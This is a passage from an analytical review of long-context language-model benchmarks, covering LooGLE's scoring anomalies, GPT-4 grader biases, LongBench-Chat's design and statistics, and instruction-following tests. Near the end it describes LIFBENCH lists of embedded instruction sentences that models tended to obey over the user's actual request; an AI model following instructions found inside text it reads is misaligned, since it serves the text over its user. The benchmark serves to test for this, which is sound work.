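| GPT4-8k | 49.31 | 1.43 | 1.24 | about 2.9 |
| LlamaIndex | 39.72 | 1.95 | 1.55 | about 2.9 |
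| GPT3.5-turbo-16k | 77.21 | 1.05 | 3.58 | about 3.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 99.07 | 1.83 | 4.31 | about 4.3 |

GPT4-32k's figures can't be right if Li and colleagues applied their rule to it. If a share *p* of the responses gets the worst score *W*, and the others average *s*, the overall score is

$$pW + (1-p)s$$

The overall deviation can't be lower than *s*, because no response can do worse than *W*. But GPT4-32k's overall deviation is 1.04, while its standard responses alone average 1.21. *W* must be about 4.35, since the open models almost never used the standard format and have overall scores close to that. GPT4-32k should then have scored about 2.9. GPT4-8k and LlamaIndex don't fit the rule either, but GPT3.5-turbo-16k does.

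One possible explanation is that someone recovered the order from the stronger systems' non-standard responses before scoring them. BIGAI, the institute behind LooGLE, describes the four measures on its project page as intended for "regularized outputs", which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the rule had applied to all the systems, GPT4-32k would have lost its apparent lead and practically tied with GPT4-8k and LlamaIndex.

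Scoring only the standard responses doesn't isolate comprehension either. GPT3.5-turbo-16k has the lowest deviation in that column, but that figure covers only the 23 percent of questions it answered in the right form, which may have been easier. The percentages imply a total of about 214 questions, so ChatGLM2-6B-32k's figure of 1.83 comes from two responses.

LooGLE also used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers to these questions were right, which gives some idea of how much the scores depend on parsing. GPT-4 accepted 64.43 percent of GPT4-32k's answers, but only 47.20 percent of the model's responses had the standard form. If both analyses used the same responses, at least 17 percent had the right content in the wrong form. For GPT3.5-turbo-16k, the figure is at least 33 percent. Those responses would get no credit from a program that enforces the format, but full credit from a grader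 that checks only the order.

Ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step" also raised accuracy on ordering events by 20 percentage points, but hardly changed it on questions that required finding several facts or drawing conclusions. Li and colleagues tested this on a third of the hand-written questions, with people checking the answers. The prompt for this test left out the demand for Roman numerals only, which a model couldn't have obeyed while writing out its reasoning.

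Li and colleagues praise GPT-4's "remarkable degree of adherence" to the format, but more than half of GPT4-32k's responses broke it. LlamaIndex did best, with about 40 percent. The short passages it retrieved may have made the instruction easier to follow, but it also used a different language model.

LongBench, L-Eval and LooGLE all report failures to follow instructions, but none of them scores these failures. LooGLE comes closest with its share of standard responses, which is in effect a compliance rate and is 47 percent for GPT4-32k. But this share covers only one formatting rule in one task, and LooGLE leaves it out of its overall comparison of models, which uses GPT-4's judgment of the answers instead.

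## Model and human graders in L-Eval and LooGLE

LongAlign's second criticism is that automatic metrics give a limited view of how well a model's responses suit people. This applies to LongBench, which computes every score by formula, but L-Eval and LooGLE also used graders that read the responses. For L-Eval, GPT-4 compared all the models on 96 of the 1,150 open-ended questions, and people rated seven models on another 85. For LooGLE, GPT-4 graded the responses to all 3,568 questions and summary requests. The criticism is therefore too broad for these two suites, though most of this grading measured agreement with a reference answer rather than human preference.

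### L-Eval's comparisons with GPT-3.5

An and colleagues used pairwise grading, in which the grader compares two responses to the same request instead of scoring one. One response always comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and the other from the model being tested. GPT-4 receives the request, the reference answer and both responses, then picks a winner or declares a tie.

Model graders sometimes favor a response because of its position, so GPT-4 judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The 96 questions therefore give 192 comparisons for each model. With *W* wins and *T* ties, the win rate is

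$$\text{win rate} = 100\cdot\frac{W + T/2}{192}$$

Claude 1.3 won 96 comparisons, tied 42 and lost 54:

$$100\cdot\frac{96+21}{192} = 60.9$$

GPT-4-32k, with 76 wins and 56 ties, scored 54.2. A model exactly as good as the opponent would score 50.

Swapping the order of the two responses keeps position bias from favoring either model, but the bias still shrinks the differences between win rates. A grader that always chose the first response would give every model one win and one loss per question, for a win rate of 50 percent. If position decided half the questions, a model that would otherwise win 70 percent would win 60 percent.

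Claude's lead over GPT-4-32k is also less certain than it looks. With only 96 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about four points, so a different set of questions could easily have reversed the seven-point lead. When GPT-3.5 graded both sets of questions, 181 in all, Claude led by only 58.68 to 56.32. The published wins and ties match these rates only if An and colleagues left out about a dozen of the 362 comparisons for each model, perhaps because their program couldn't find a verdict in GPT-3.5's output.

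An and colleagues used so few questions because of the cost. Grading the 96 questions cost about $5, presumably for each model, or 2.6 cents per comparison. At that rate, grading all 1,150 open-ended questions would have cost about $60 per model, or about $1,200 for the 20 or so model setups compared. In 2023, they put the cost of grading four models on four complete datasets at about $100, which they changed to $125 in the version of their paper published in 2024.

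### L-Eval's human ratings

Three doctoral students rated responses for L-Eval on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 1 to responses that were no help, a 2 to those that mostly missed the question but contained something useful, a 3 to those that were partly correct but had errors or important omissions, a 4 to those that were mostly correct with minor problems, and a 5 to those that were close to human quality or better.

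The students first practiced on a document that An and colleagues had already scored, and received detailed feedback. During the rating, they saw the reference answer but not the models' names. An and colleagues suggested spending 30 minutes reading each document and 15 minutes grading seven responses. If the 15 minutes applied to each question, 12 documents and 85 questions would take about 27 hours, close to the 30 or so that each student needed.

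The students agreed fairly well. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.66. All three ranked the seven models in the same order.

Thirty minutes isn't enough to read the longest documents, however. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 7,500 words in that time, while the books and scripts in L-Eval's NarrativeQA task average 62,335 tokens, or well over 40,000 words. For these, the students must have relied heavily on the reference answer or searched for particular passages.

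The scale combines comprehension, instruction following and some matters of taste, so a response that misreads the document and one that ignores the request can both receive a 1. The ratings are the closest measure of human preference in either suite, although the three raters specialize in long-context models and may not value the same things as ordinary users.

The ratings also make it possible to check the model graders for bias, because Claude's responses were much longer when the prompt didn't state a length.

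| Length stated? | Students' rating of Claude | Students' rating of the opponent | Claude's win rate, judged by GPT-4 (%) | Claude's win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3.08 | 3.00 | 53.23 | 76.68 |
| Yes | 4.04 | 3.58 | 60.88 | 63.75 |

The students judged Claude barely better than its opponent when the prompt stated no length, and clearly better when it did. GPT-4 also rated Claude higher when the prompt stated a length, but GPT-3.5 rated it lower, probably because it had rewarded Claude's original responses for their length. GPT-4 was the better grader, since it also ranked all seven models in the same order as the students when the prompt stated a length.

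### LooGLE's two grading prompts

LooGLE grades outputs with the 8,000-token version of GPT-4, using one prompt for answers to questions and another for summaries.

For question-answering tasks, GPT-4 receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It must decide whether the two answers mean the same thing and output only "True" or "False". The score is the percentage of answers it marks "True".

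GPT-4 scores the model's summary from 0 to 100 for completeness, consistency, fluency and grammar, using the paper's abstract as the reference.

Li and colleagues also had people check answers, but those people likewise judged whether an answer matched the reference. The next table shows what the other graders were given.

| Grader | Request | Reference | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in L-Eval | Yes | Yes | No |
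| Students in L-Eval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 on LooGLE's questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 on LooGLE's summaries | No | Yes | No |

The true-or-false prompt measures only agreement with the reference, not form, so GPT-4 could accept event orders that broke the rule about Roman numerals. It also gives no partial credit. One hand-written question asks what a character named Guy did to improve his life, and the reference lists seven efforts, including psychotherapy, a letter to his former girlfriend Jen and renovating a house. GPT4-32k's answer covers several of these but omits the letter, and it adds that Guy built a tree house for his nephews. The grader must mark this answer as either the same as the reference or different, though neither is accurate.

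The prompt for grading summaries mixes agreement with the reference and writing quality. Two of its four criteria, fluency and grammar, don't depend on the content of the paper being summarized. The three OpenAI models that read the papers directly scored between 82.84 and 86.84, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k first. The grader doesn't see the request, so this prompt couldn't test instruction following even if the request had set a word limit or named an audience.

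L-Eval's pairwise prompt comes closest to measuring preference, because the grader chooses the better of two responses. The grader also sees the request, so it can mark down a response that ignores the instructions. But the verdict is only a win, a loss or a tie, and doesn't record whether a response lost because of its facts, form or style. The verdict also reflects GPT-4's preference, within limits set by the reference answer.

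### Grading without the document

A grader that has the same short input as the tested model can work out the answer itself. An and colleagues point out that this wasn't possible for L-Eval, because its documents were too long for GPT-4. The documents average about 22,000 tokens when weighted by the number of open-ended questions on each. The grader therefore had to treat the reference answer as correct.

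One LooGLE question asks whether *Reader's Digest* and the journalist Alexander Cockburn agree about the Mujahideen, and the reference answer is "No." GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k answered no, adding that the magazine generally portrayed the fighters as heroes, while Cockburn criticized American support for them. The article may say all of this, but a grader with only the reference answer to compare against can't check it, and would presumably have accepted a made-up explanation too.

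The opposite error is also possible. For another question, about why the American government created relocation programs for Native Americans, the reference answer is "To expand their employment opportunities." GPT4-32k gave this reason and added that the programs were part of a shift toward tribal self-determination. Even if the article makes that connection, the model gets no credit for it.

The following table compares a careful grader that has read the document with one that has only the reference.

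| Response | Grader with the document | Grader with only the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer alone | Correct | Correct |
| The reference answer and a true detail | Correct, perhaps more useful | Correct, with no extra credit |
| The reference answer and an invented detail | Partly wrong | Probably correct |
| A different answer that the document supports equally well | Correct | Wrong |
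| The same mistake as the reference | Wrong | Correct |

An and colleagues tried to counter the graders' preference for long, detailed responses by adding a rule to the grading prompt that details missing from the reference "cannot be considered as advantages" and should not affect the verdict.

The rule stops a model from winning by padding its answer. But it treats true and invented details alike, so a grader that follows it fully would not penalize invented ones. The rule makes sense for questions with short, factual answers, where extra details rarely matter much.

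The rule works badly for L-Eval's paper reviews. A model might find a serious flaw that the human reviewer missed, which is what someone asking for a review would want, but GPT-4 has to disregard the flaw because it isn't in the reference. A response that repeats the human reviewer's points is therefore likely to score higher than one with better points of its own.

There is some evidence that models invented details, but it is unknown how often the graders missed them. Li and colleagues manually examined why models failed on LooGLE's hand-written questions. For questions that required a calculation, 31 percent of the failures involved evidence that was not in the document, compared with 14 to 15 percent for questions that required collecting several facts or drawing conclusions. This analysis covered only failures, so it did not count invented details in answers that the grader accepted.

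### Graders that read the document

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong model graders such as GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The L-Eval and LooGLE papers both cite it as part of their justification for grading with GPT-4. But that result comes from ordinary chat questions, not requests about long documents that the grader can't see.

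Many newer models have context windows large enough for the document, so a grader no longer has to work without it. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, which tests whether models grade well with that much text. The grader receives a question, an input of up to 128,000 tokens and two to four responses, and has to pick the better response or rank them all.

In the first test, four open models judged pairs of responses. With inputs under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. One model with 70 billion parameters scored zero on long reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens. It probably gave no usable verdicts, since guessing would have produced some correct ones.

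Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better. It averaged about 59 percent on the seven pairwise tasks, with results ranging from 37 percent on code to 84 percent on learning from examples. When ranking four responses, it got the whole order right 8.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for guessing.

Tang and colleagues found that graders with long inputs often ignored the required output format or judged without using the document. Others wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. LongAlign's first criticism was about the same kind of weakness in the models being tested.

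These results measure agreement with automatic metrics, not with people. Tang and colleagues decided which response was better by using a metric suited to each task, such as ROUGE-L for summaries. A grader that preferred an accurate summary to one with more matching words would be marked wrong. The low scores on summaries are therefore weak evidence against the graders, although using ROUGE-L doesn't explain why a grader would fail to give a verdict.

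Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared newer graders, including ordinary language models and decision models, on several benchmarks, one of which was Long-RewardBench. Decision models return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The best of them trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs, although several matched it on short ones.

Other studies of 2026 compared model graders with people directly, but on narrower tasks:

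- *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory over long tasks, reports that its grader matched human labels on 92.67 percent of 300 answers. The people saw only the question, the reference and the answer. They had no way to notice an invented detail or a faulty reference, so their agreement with the grader doesn't rule out either problem.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the people also had the relevant legal documents. They agreed with the model grader on 88.3 percent of answers. The grader rejected 15 percent of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3 percent of those that people rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.
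- *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. The grader, GPT-5.4, saw the passages that the chatbot had used. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.40 on whether answers stuck to those passages and only 0.14 on whether they were correct. On correctness, it was more generous than the people were.

The last of these studies is small and uses short passages, but it shows that a grader given the source text can still judge differently from people. None of the three studies tests whether graders that read a whole long document agree with people who have also read it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) deals with a related problem, grading long responses. Its responses average over 9,000 tokens, so a grader has to check whether distant sections are consistent.

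Model graders still show the biases that An and colleagues worried about. On one set of short prompts, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy when the worse response was the more elaborate one, and most of the decision models lost 15 to 33 points. On another set, swapping the order of the two responses changed 8 to 13 percent of the verdicts from the strongest decision models and 39 percent of those from the weakest.

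Grading has also become cheaper, at least for short prompts. According to Subramanian, grading 16 responses to one prompt costs about 8 cents with GPT-5.6 using reasoning and 13 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both work out to less than a cent per response, whereas each of L-Eval's comparisons cost 2.6 cents in 2023. Adding a 22,000-token document to the prompt would raise the cost considerably, since the rest of the prompt is usually far shorter.

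Reference answers still have advantages besides price. On a benchmark of pairs where one response is correct, Subramanian's decision models did much better when they also received a reference answer written by GPT-5.6. One of them, Jev, improved from 82.3 to 91.4 percent accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which also tests safety and instruction following, a reference lowered the scores of the four models that had done best without one, and Jev's score fell from 81.7 to 75.4. This is roughly what one would expect if a reference helps to check facts but is a poor guide to the other qualities of a good response.

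Researchers still grade long-context answers against references. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a study of training models on long inputs, scores answers to LongBench's questions with a model grader and by checking whether they contain the reference answer, then keeps the higher score. For some of its training tasks, the grading prompt includes a rule that "Yes, because..." is correct if the reference is "Yes", whatever reason follows.

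## LongBench-Chat, a test built from long user queries

Bai and colleagues designed LongBench-Chat to address both of their criticisms. It has 50 queries, 40 in English and 10 in Chinese, about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The queries cover common uses of long texts, such as asking questions about a document, summarizing it and working with code. GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10.

### Where the queries come from

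Bai and colleagues wrote 30 of the queries themselves, trying to imitate what real users ask. They avoided popular texts that models might have memorized and questions that a model could answer without reading the text.

The other 20 queries come from LooGLE's hand-written questions. This is an odd source for a test meant to correct LooGLE's faults, since LooGLE's requirement for definite, objective answers shaped at least 40 percent of the queries. LongBench-Chat does grade these questions better, because its scale from 1 to 10 allows partial credit, which LooGLE's true-or-false grading ruled out.

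For each query, experts read the whole text and wrote a reference answer, which at least two experts then checked. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the texts average 35,571 words (or characters, for Chinese). That is about four times the average for LongBench's single-document questions.

### Three scored examples

GPT-4 rates a response without seeing the document. Its prompt contains, in this order:

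1. the scoring instructions
2. the query and the reference answer
3. three other responses to the same query, each with a score from Bai and colleagues
4. the response to rate

The scored examples are the main advance over the graders in L-Eval and LooGLE. A reference answer lists what a response should contain, but not how many points to deduct for an omission. If an example that leaves out one of four reasons has a score of 7, GPT-4 can treat a similar omission the same way. The program shuffles the examples in each run, and the final score is the average of two ratings.

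The instructions also tell GPT-4 to check any additional information in the response and deduct points if it is wrong or irrelevant. Without the document, GPT-4 can judge whether that information is relevant, but often not whether it is accurate.

Bai and colleagues report that grading all 50 responses once takes about 32,000 tokens and costs $0.96. That is about 640 tokens per query, of which the fixed instructions and labels use roughly 300. The remaining 340 or so cover the query, the reference answer, the three examples and the new response, so these average about 50 words each. Most responses in the test must therefore be short, although Bai and colleagues had criticized earlier suites for their limited assessment of longer responses.

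### Agreement with two experts

To check GPT-4's ratings, Bai and colleagues collected 300 responses from six models. Two doctoral students each scored 200 of them, so both presumably scored about 100 of the same responses. The table shows how closely the scores agreed. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, and Kendall's tau is the measure An and colleagues used for L-Eval.

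| | The two experts | GPT-4 with the reference only, and experts | GPT-4 with the reference and examples, and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.817 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| Kendall | 0.694 | 0.656 | 0.716 |

This check is more demanding than L-Eval's because it compares scores for individual responses instead of averages for seven models. When GPT-4 was given examples, its scores also differed from the experts' by no more than 0.1 on average. GPT-4 didn't favor long responses, and it penalized excessively long ones.

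GPT-4 appears to agree with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Bai and colleagues conclude that it agrees more closely, but the data is too limited to show this. With 100 shared responses, the experts' correlation of 0.817 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.87, which includes GPT-4's 0.844. As with L-Eval, large differences in quality among the models probably raised the agreement.

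### What the graders look for

How much we learn from agreement with experts depends on the criteria they used. The next table compares the criteria for LongBench-Chat with those in the prompt that Bai and colleagues wrote to regrade answers to LongBench's questions with GPT-4.

| Criterion | GPT-4 on LongBench-Chat | Experts on LongBench-Chat | GPT-4 on LongBench's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, compared with the reference | High priority | Main criterion | High priority |
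| Covers all the points | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful to the user | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Additional information | Deduct if wrong or irrelevant | Check against the document | Not mentioned |
| Too long | Not mentioned | May deduct | Not mentioned |
| Keeps to a requested format, length or audience | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row shows a serious gap in a test of instruction following. Suppose a user asks for a report's three main recommendations, in one sentence each, for a reader with no technical background, and the model gives the right three in long technical paragraphs. Under the experts' criteria, the response would get nearly full marks, perhaps with a deduction for wordiness. GPT-4 might deduct something for limited helpfulness, but its prompt doesn't include an instruction to check the number of sentences or the level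 of language.

Bai and colleagues list reasoning, coding, summarization and translation among the aspects of instruction following that LongBench-Chat covers. These are kinds of task. Doing the right task is part of following an instruction, and a model that summarizes when asked to translate would score badly. But the test has no separate score for the other requirements a request can include.

Bai and colleagues also avoided very open-ended requests, such as writing a poem about the text, because GPT-4 could not judge the result from a reference answer and a few examples. Avoiding such requests would exclude their own rap request, as would LooGLE's rules.

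LongBench-Chat does more to address the second criticism, because it has GPT-4 read each response instead of counting words. But the experts scored how well each response covered the reference answer, and didn't choose which of two responses they would rather receive. Their agreement with GPT-4 therefore supports using it to grade correctness and completeness, but is weaker evidence that its scores reflect human preference.

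### Long training data and a split between two tests

A training experiment provides the best evidence that LongBench-Chat measures something LongBench misses. Bai and colleagues trained several versions of ChatGLM3-6B-64k, a base model with a 64,000-token context window. They trained each version on the same short conversations that users had shared online, plus a different set of long examples.

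The LongAlign examples come from 10,000 texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, taken from nine sources. For each text, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 wrote five questions and answered one. The alternative dataset, LongAlpaca, is older and has 9,000 long examples about academic papers and books and 3,000 short ones.

GPT-4 graded the responses on both benchmarks. For LongBench, it rated answers to questions from 1 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (correct and comprehensive) and summaries from 1 to 5. Bai and colleagues then rescaled these ratings to 0–100. MT-Bench, in the last column, tests short chat requests and also uses GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10.

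| Long training data | LongBench-Chat | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 58.7 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 5.34 |
| LongAlign, 5,000 examples | 5.97 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 5.51 |
| LongAlign, 10,000 examples | 6.21 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 5.50 |
| LongAlpaca, 12,000 examples | 4.46 | 65.8 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 4.93 |

Adding 10,000 LongAlign examples raised the LongBench-Chat score by 2.48 points, or 28 percent of the possible range. The score for questions on one document rose by only 5.3 points out of 100. Part of the LongBench-Chat gain could come from a difference in training method, because every version except the one without long data was trained using packing with loss weighting.

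The LongAlpaca version did slightly better than the LongAlign version on LongBench's questions but 1.75 points worse on LongBench-Chat. Overlap scores can't explain the difference, since GPT-4 graded both tests. If LongBench measures comprehension and LongBench-Chat adds instruction following, the LongAlpaca version understood documents equally well but was worse at doing what people asked. That would support the first criticism. Its lower MT-Bench score is consistent with this, since it suggests the version also handled short requests worse.

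### Other explanations for the split

The two grading prompts may account for some of it. For example, a response that gives the right date and adds two irrelevant details could get full marks under the LongBench prompt for being correct and comprehensive, but GPT-4 should deduct points for those details under the LongBench-Chat prompt.

LongAlpaca may well teach models to write such responses. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 examples from each of seven training datasets and had a model split each answer into reasoning steps and check them against the text. On average, the text or earlier steps supported 90.5 percent of the steps in LongAlign's answers, the highest share of the seven, but only 57.2 percent in LongAlpaca's, the lowest. A model trained on LongAlpaca could learn to add unfounded claims, which only one of the two prompts penalizes.

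Another possibility is that each training set resembles the test on which it did better. Bai and colleagues attribute LongAlpaca's advantage on LongBench mainly to two tasks, 2WikiMultihopQA, which draws on Wikipedia, and NarrativeQA, which draws on novels. Resemblance could explain the NarrativeQA result, since LongAlpaca contains many books. It explains the 2WikiMultihopQA result less well, because Wikipedia is one of LongAlign's nine sources but, by Bai and colleagues' description, not one of LongAlpaca's.

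LongAlign's data also resembles LongBench-Chat, which the same team wrote. It includes code, Wikipedia articles and Chinese texts, and its questions ask for summaries, reasoning and specific information. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on short conversations and on long examples made with the LongAlign method. Meta's own chat version was clearly better at short requests, scoring 8.13 on MT-Bench against 7.12 for Zhang and colleagues' version. On LongBench-Chat, however, Meta's version scored 6.02 and theirs 6.98. Meta's version may have followed instructions less well when the input was long, or the long examples may have taught Zhang and colleagues' version to write the kind of answer that scores well on LongBench-Chat. With another model, GLM-4-9B, the developer's own version scored higher on both tests.

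The requests differ too, but it's unclear how much this matters. If more demanding instructions caused the split, it should be larger on the 30 queries that Bai and colleagues wrote than on the 20 from LooGLE, but they don't report results for the two groups separately.

Input length could also explain much of what long training data adds. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B with a 64,000-token window for *GATEAU*, their paper on a method for selecting useful training examples. They trained the model on either all the short conversations or the first 10 percent of them, each with and without the 10,000 LongAlign examples. The table converts their LongBench-Chat and MT-Bench scores to the ten-point scale. Their scores for LongBench's questions look higher than Bai and colleagues' because they apparently rescaled the ratings differently, with 33.3 as the lowest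 possible score.

| Short conversations | LongAlign examples | LongBench-Chat | Questions on one document | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 3.74 | 71.9 | 5.37 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.88 | 74.1 | 5.43 |
| 10 percent | None | 3.62 | 76.1 | 5.05 |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 5.08 | 74.3 | 4.77 |

In the last two rows, the long examples raised the LongBench-Chat score by almost 1.5 points, while both other scores fell slightly, so the gain can't come from improvement on LongBench's questions or short requests. But the model had trained on much longer texts, and LongBench-Chat's inputs are far longer than LongBench's.

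A separate experiment by Bai and colleagues supports this. They hid one sentence in a text of up to 60,000 tokens and asked the model to retrieve it, and the model made fewer errors when it was trained on more long data. A model that can't find the relevant passage will do badly on LongBench-Chat however well it follows instructions, so some of the gain probably comes from better comprehension of very long inputs.

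Giving a model the same queries with only the relevant pages could separate the two abilities. If its responses improved greatly, the main problem would be finding the information. If they stayed bad, the problem would more likely be reasoning about the information or following the request. Neither group reports such a test.

Si and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on LongAlpaca. It scored 4.56 on LongBench-Chat, against 4.88 for LongAlign, a gap of 0.32 instead of 1.75. LongAlpaca again did slightly better on LongBench's questions, this time scored by overlap, and clearly worse on MT-Bench, with 4.73 against 5.43. The results split in the same direction as before, but the size of the gap on LongBench-Chat seems to depend heavily on the base model or the training setup.

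### How precise is an average over 50 queries?

With only 50 queries, chance also plays a part. If *s* is the standard deviation of a model's ratings across *n* queries, the standard error of its average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The papers don't report *s*, but 2.5 is a reasonable assumption for a ten-point scale. A model that received every rating from 1 to 10 equally often would have a standard deviation of 2.9. With *s* = 2.5,

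$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.35$$

A model with an average of 6.2 could therefore easily have scored anywhere from 5.5 to 6.9 on a different set of similar queries.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both answer the same queries and tend to find the same ones hard. If their ratings have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is

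$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

This is 0.5 if the ratings are unrelated and 0.35 if *r* is 0.5. With either value, the gain of 2.48 points from LongAlign's data is far too large for the choice of test queries to explain. The same is true of LongAlpaca's deficit of 1.75 points on ChatGLM3, but the choice of queries could explain its deficit of 0.32 on Llama-2-7B.

Many of the other comparisons are less reliable. Bai and colleagues trained ChatGLM3 on the same data in four ways, which differed mainly in how they grouped examples of different lengths and weighted their errors. The four versions scored 5.40, 5.76, 5.87 and 6.21. The lowest-scoring method, which batches examples of similar length together, scored highest when used to train Llama-2-7B.

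LongAlign concludes that loss weighting, which gives each example equal influence on training, greatly improves LongBench-Chat scores when combined with packing. Scores rose by 0.45 points on ChatGLM3 and 0.21 on Llama-2-7B. Neither gain is much larger than the standard error, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

Repeating an experiment can change the score by more than that. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B trained on the full LongAlign data scored between 5.89 and 6.38, depending on the method. Si and colleagues got 4.88 with the same base model and long data. They used the same queries and tried to match the version of GPT-4, so the difference of at least a point must come from training, how they generated the responses, or the grader. LongBench-Chat scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

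The average rating can also miss a difference that people notice. Zhang and colleagues further trained their Llama-3.1-8B model to favor responses that a model grader had scored highly. Its LongBench-Chat score, this time graded by GPT-4o, rose only from 6.98 to 7.26. Two of the researchers then compared the old and new responses without knowing which was which. They preferred the new one in 54 percent of cases and the old one in 8 percent, and called the rest ties. They had helped develop the method, so independent judges would have been better. Still, such a clear preference alongside a gain of 0.28 suggests that comparing responses directly is more sensitive than rating them separately.

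### Later use

Several developers adopted LongBench-Chat within a year. Zhipu AI, where some of the benchmark's creators worked, was one of the first. Its report on the GLM-4 models, *ChatGLM* (2024), gives separate LongBench-Chat results for English and Chinese, on a scale of 100.

| Model | English (40 queries) | Chinese (10 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
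| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 87.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The developers graded the responses several times and averaged the results, which reduces variation in the grading but doesn't make up for the small number of queries. They state that GLM-4 outperformed the best of the other models on Chinese prompts. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus was 1.3 points out of 100, or 1.3 rating points in total across ten responses.

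The report presents LongBench-Chat as a test of handling long texts. It measures instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of short prompts with requirements that a program can check. So the company behind LongBench-Chat apparently didn't treat it as its main test of instruction following.

Alibaba's Qwen team also used LongBench-Chat. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) includes it as one of three long-context benchmarks, and the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a test of "human preference alignment in long-context tasks". By then, strong models were too close to the top of the scale for the benchmark to separate them. Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter version scored 8.70 and its 72-billion-parameter version 8.72, a difference of one rating point in total across the 50 queries. On LV-Eval, another long-context benchmark, the larger model led by 5.6 points out of 100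 on 128,000-token inputs. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) used RULER, a set of synthetic tasks, to assess long-context ability.

LongBench-Chat seems to have largely gone out of use since then, though some developers may still run it. LongAlign's training data has stayed in use longer. *LongCrafter* (2026) introduces a newer training dataset and compares it with LongAlign's, but takes its main results from LongBench, LongBench v2 and LooGLE. It also has a model rate responses for helpfulness, logic, faithfulness to the text and completeness.

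The *LongForge* paper by Chen and colleagues, from October 2026, also uses LongAlign's data for comparison and does not include LongBench-Chat among its six benchmarks. Models trained on LongAlign's data and on LongAlpaca's had similar average scores on those benchmarks, 41.3 and 40.4 with one base model and 50.3 and 51.6 with another. All six mainly test whether a model can find and use information in a long input, so they could easily miss a difference in how well the two datasets teach a model to follow requests.

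## Long inputs with explicit, checkable instructions

LongBench-Chat relies on GPT-4 to judge how well a response answers the request. An alternative is to break the request into separate constraints and have a program check each one. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes how IFEval did this for short prompts in 2023. IFEval has about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Checking these constraints doesn't require a reference answer or a grader's opinion.

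With long inputs, an instruction can cause trouble in several ways, and a model that copes with one may fail at another:

- **An instruction about a document.** A user supplies a report and asks for its main findings as a JSON list.
- **An instruction inside a document.** A user asks an assistant to pay an expense claim, and a rule on page 31 of the company handbook determines whether it may.
- **Many instructions at once.** A user asks for a text that meets 50 requirements, with or without a long document.

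### An instruction about a document

*LiveBench* (2024) includes a simple test of this kind. The model receives an article from *The Guardian* and has to summarize, paraphrase or simplify it, or write a story based on it, while meeting several randomly chosen constraints. The score depends only on the constraints, so a summary that misstates the article can still get full marks. This is the opposite of LongBench's weakness. The articles are also far shorter than the documents in the 2023 suites.

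*LIFBENCH* (2024) tests models on much longer inputs, with 11 tasks across three scenarios. Each prompt starts with a short description of the situation, followed by the long text and then the instruction. The similarly named *LIFEBENCH* (2025) is a different benchmark, which tests whether models write responses of a requested length.

| Scenario | Long text | What the model has to do | Requests | Share of overall score |
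|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | A numbered list of random identifiers and short sentences | Six tasks: return one or more items by position, or in relation to another item | 1,986 | 32% |
| MultiDoc | Many documents of 300 to 500 tokens, with fields such as title, date and source | Find the duplicates, or label every document by a given rule | 300 | 34% |
| OneDoc | Essays joined into one text, with some sentences tagged as key information | Repeat key sentences, extract particular ones, or say whether a given sentence is key | 480 | 33% |

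The short sentences in the list are instructions from a dataset for training chat models. The team had noticed that models tended to follow these instead of the real instruction at the end, so the list also tests whether a model can tell the user's request from text it should only read.

The 2,766 requests come from varying three things:

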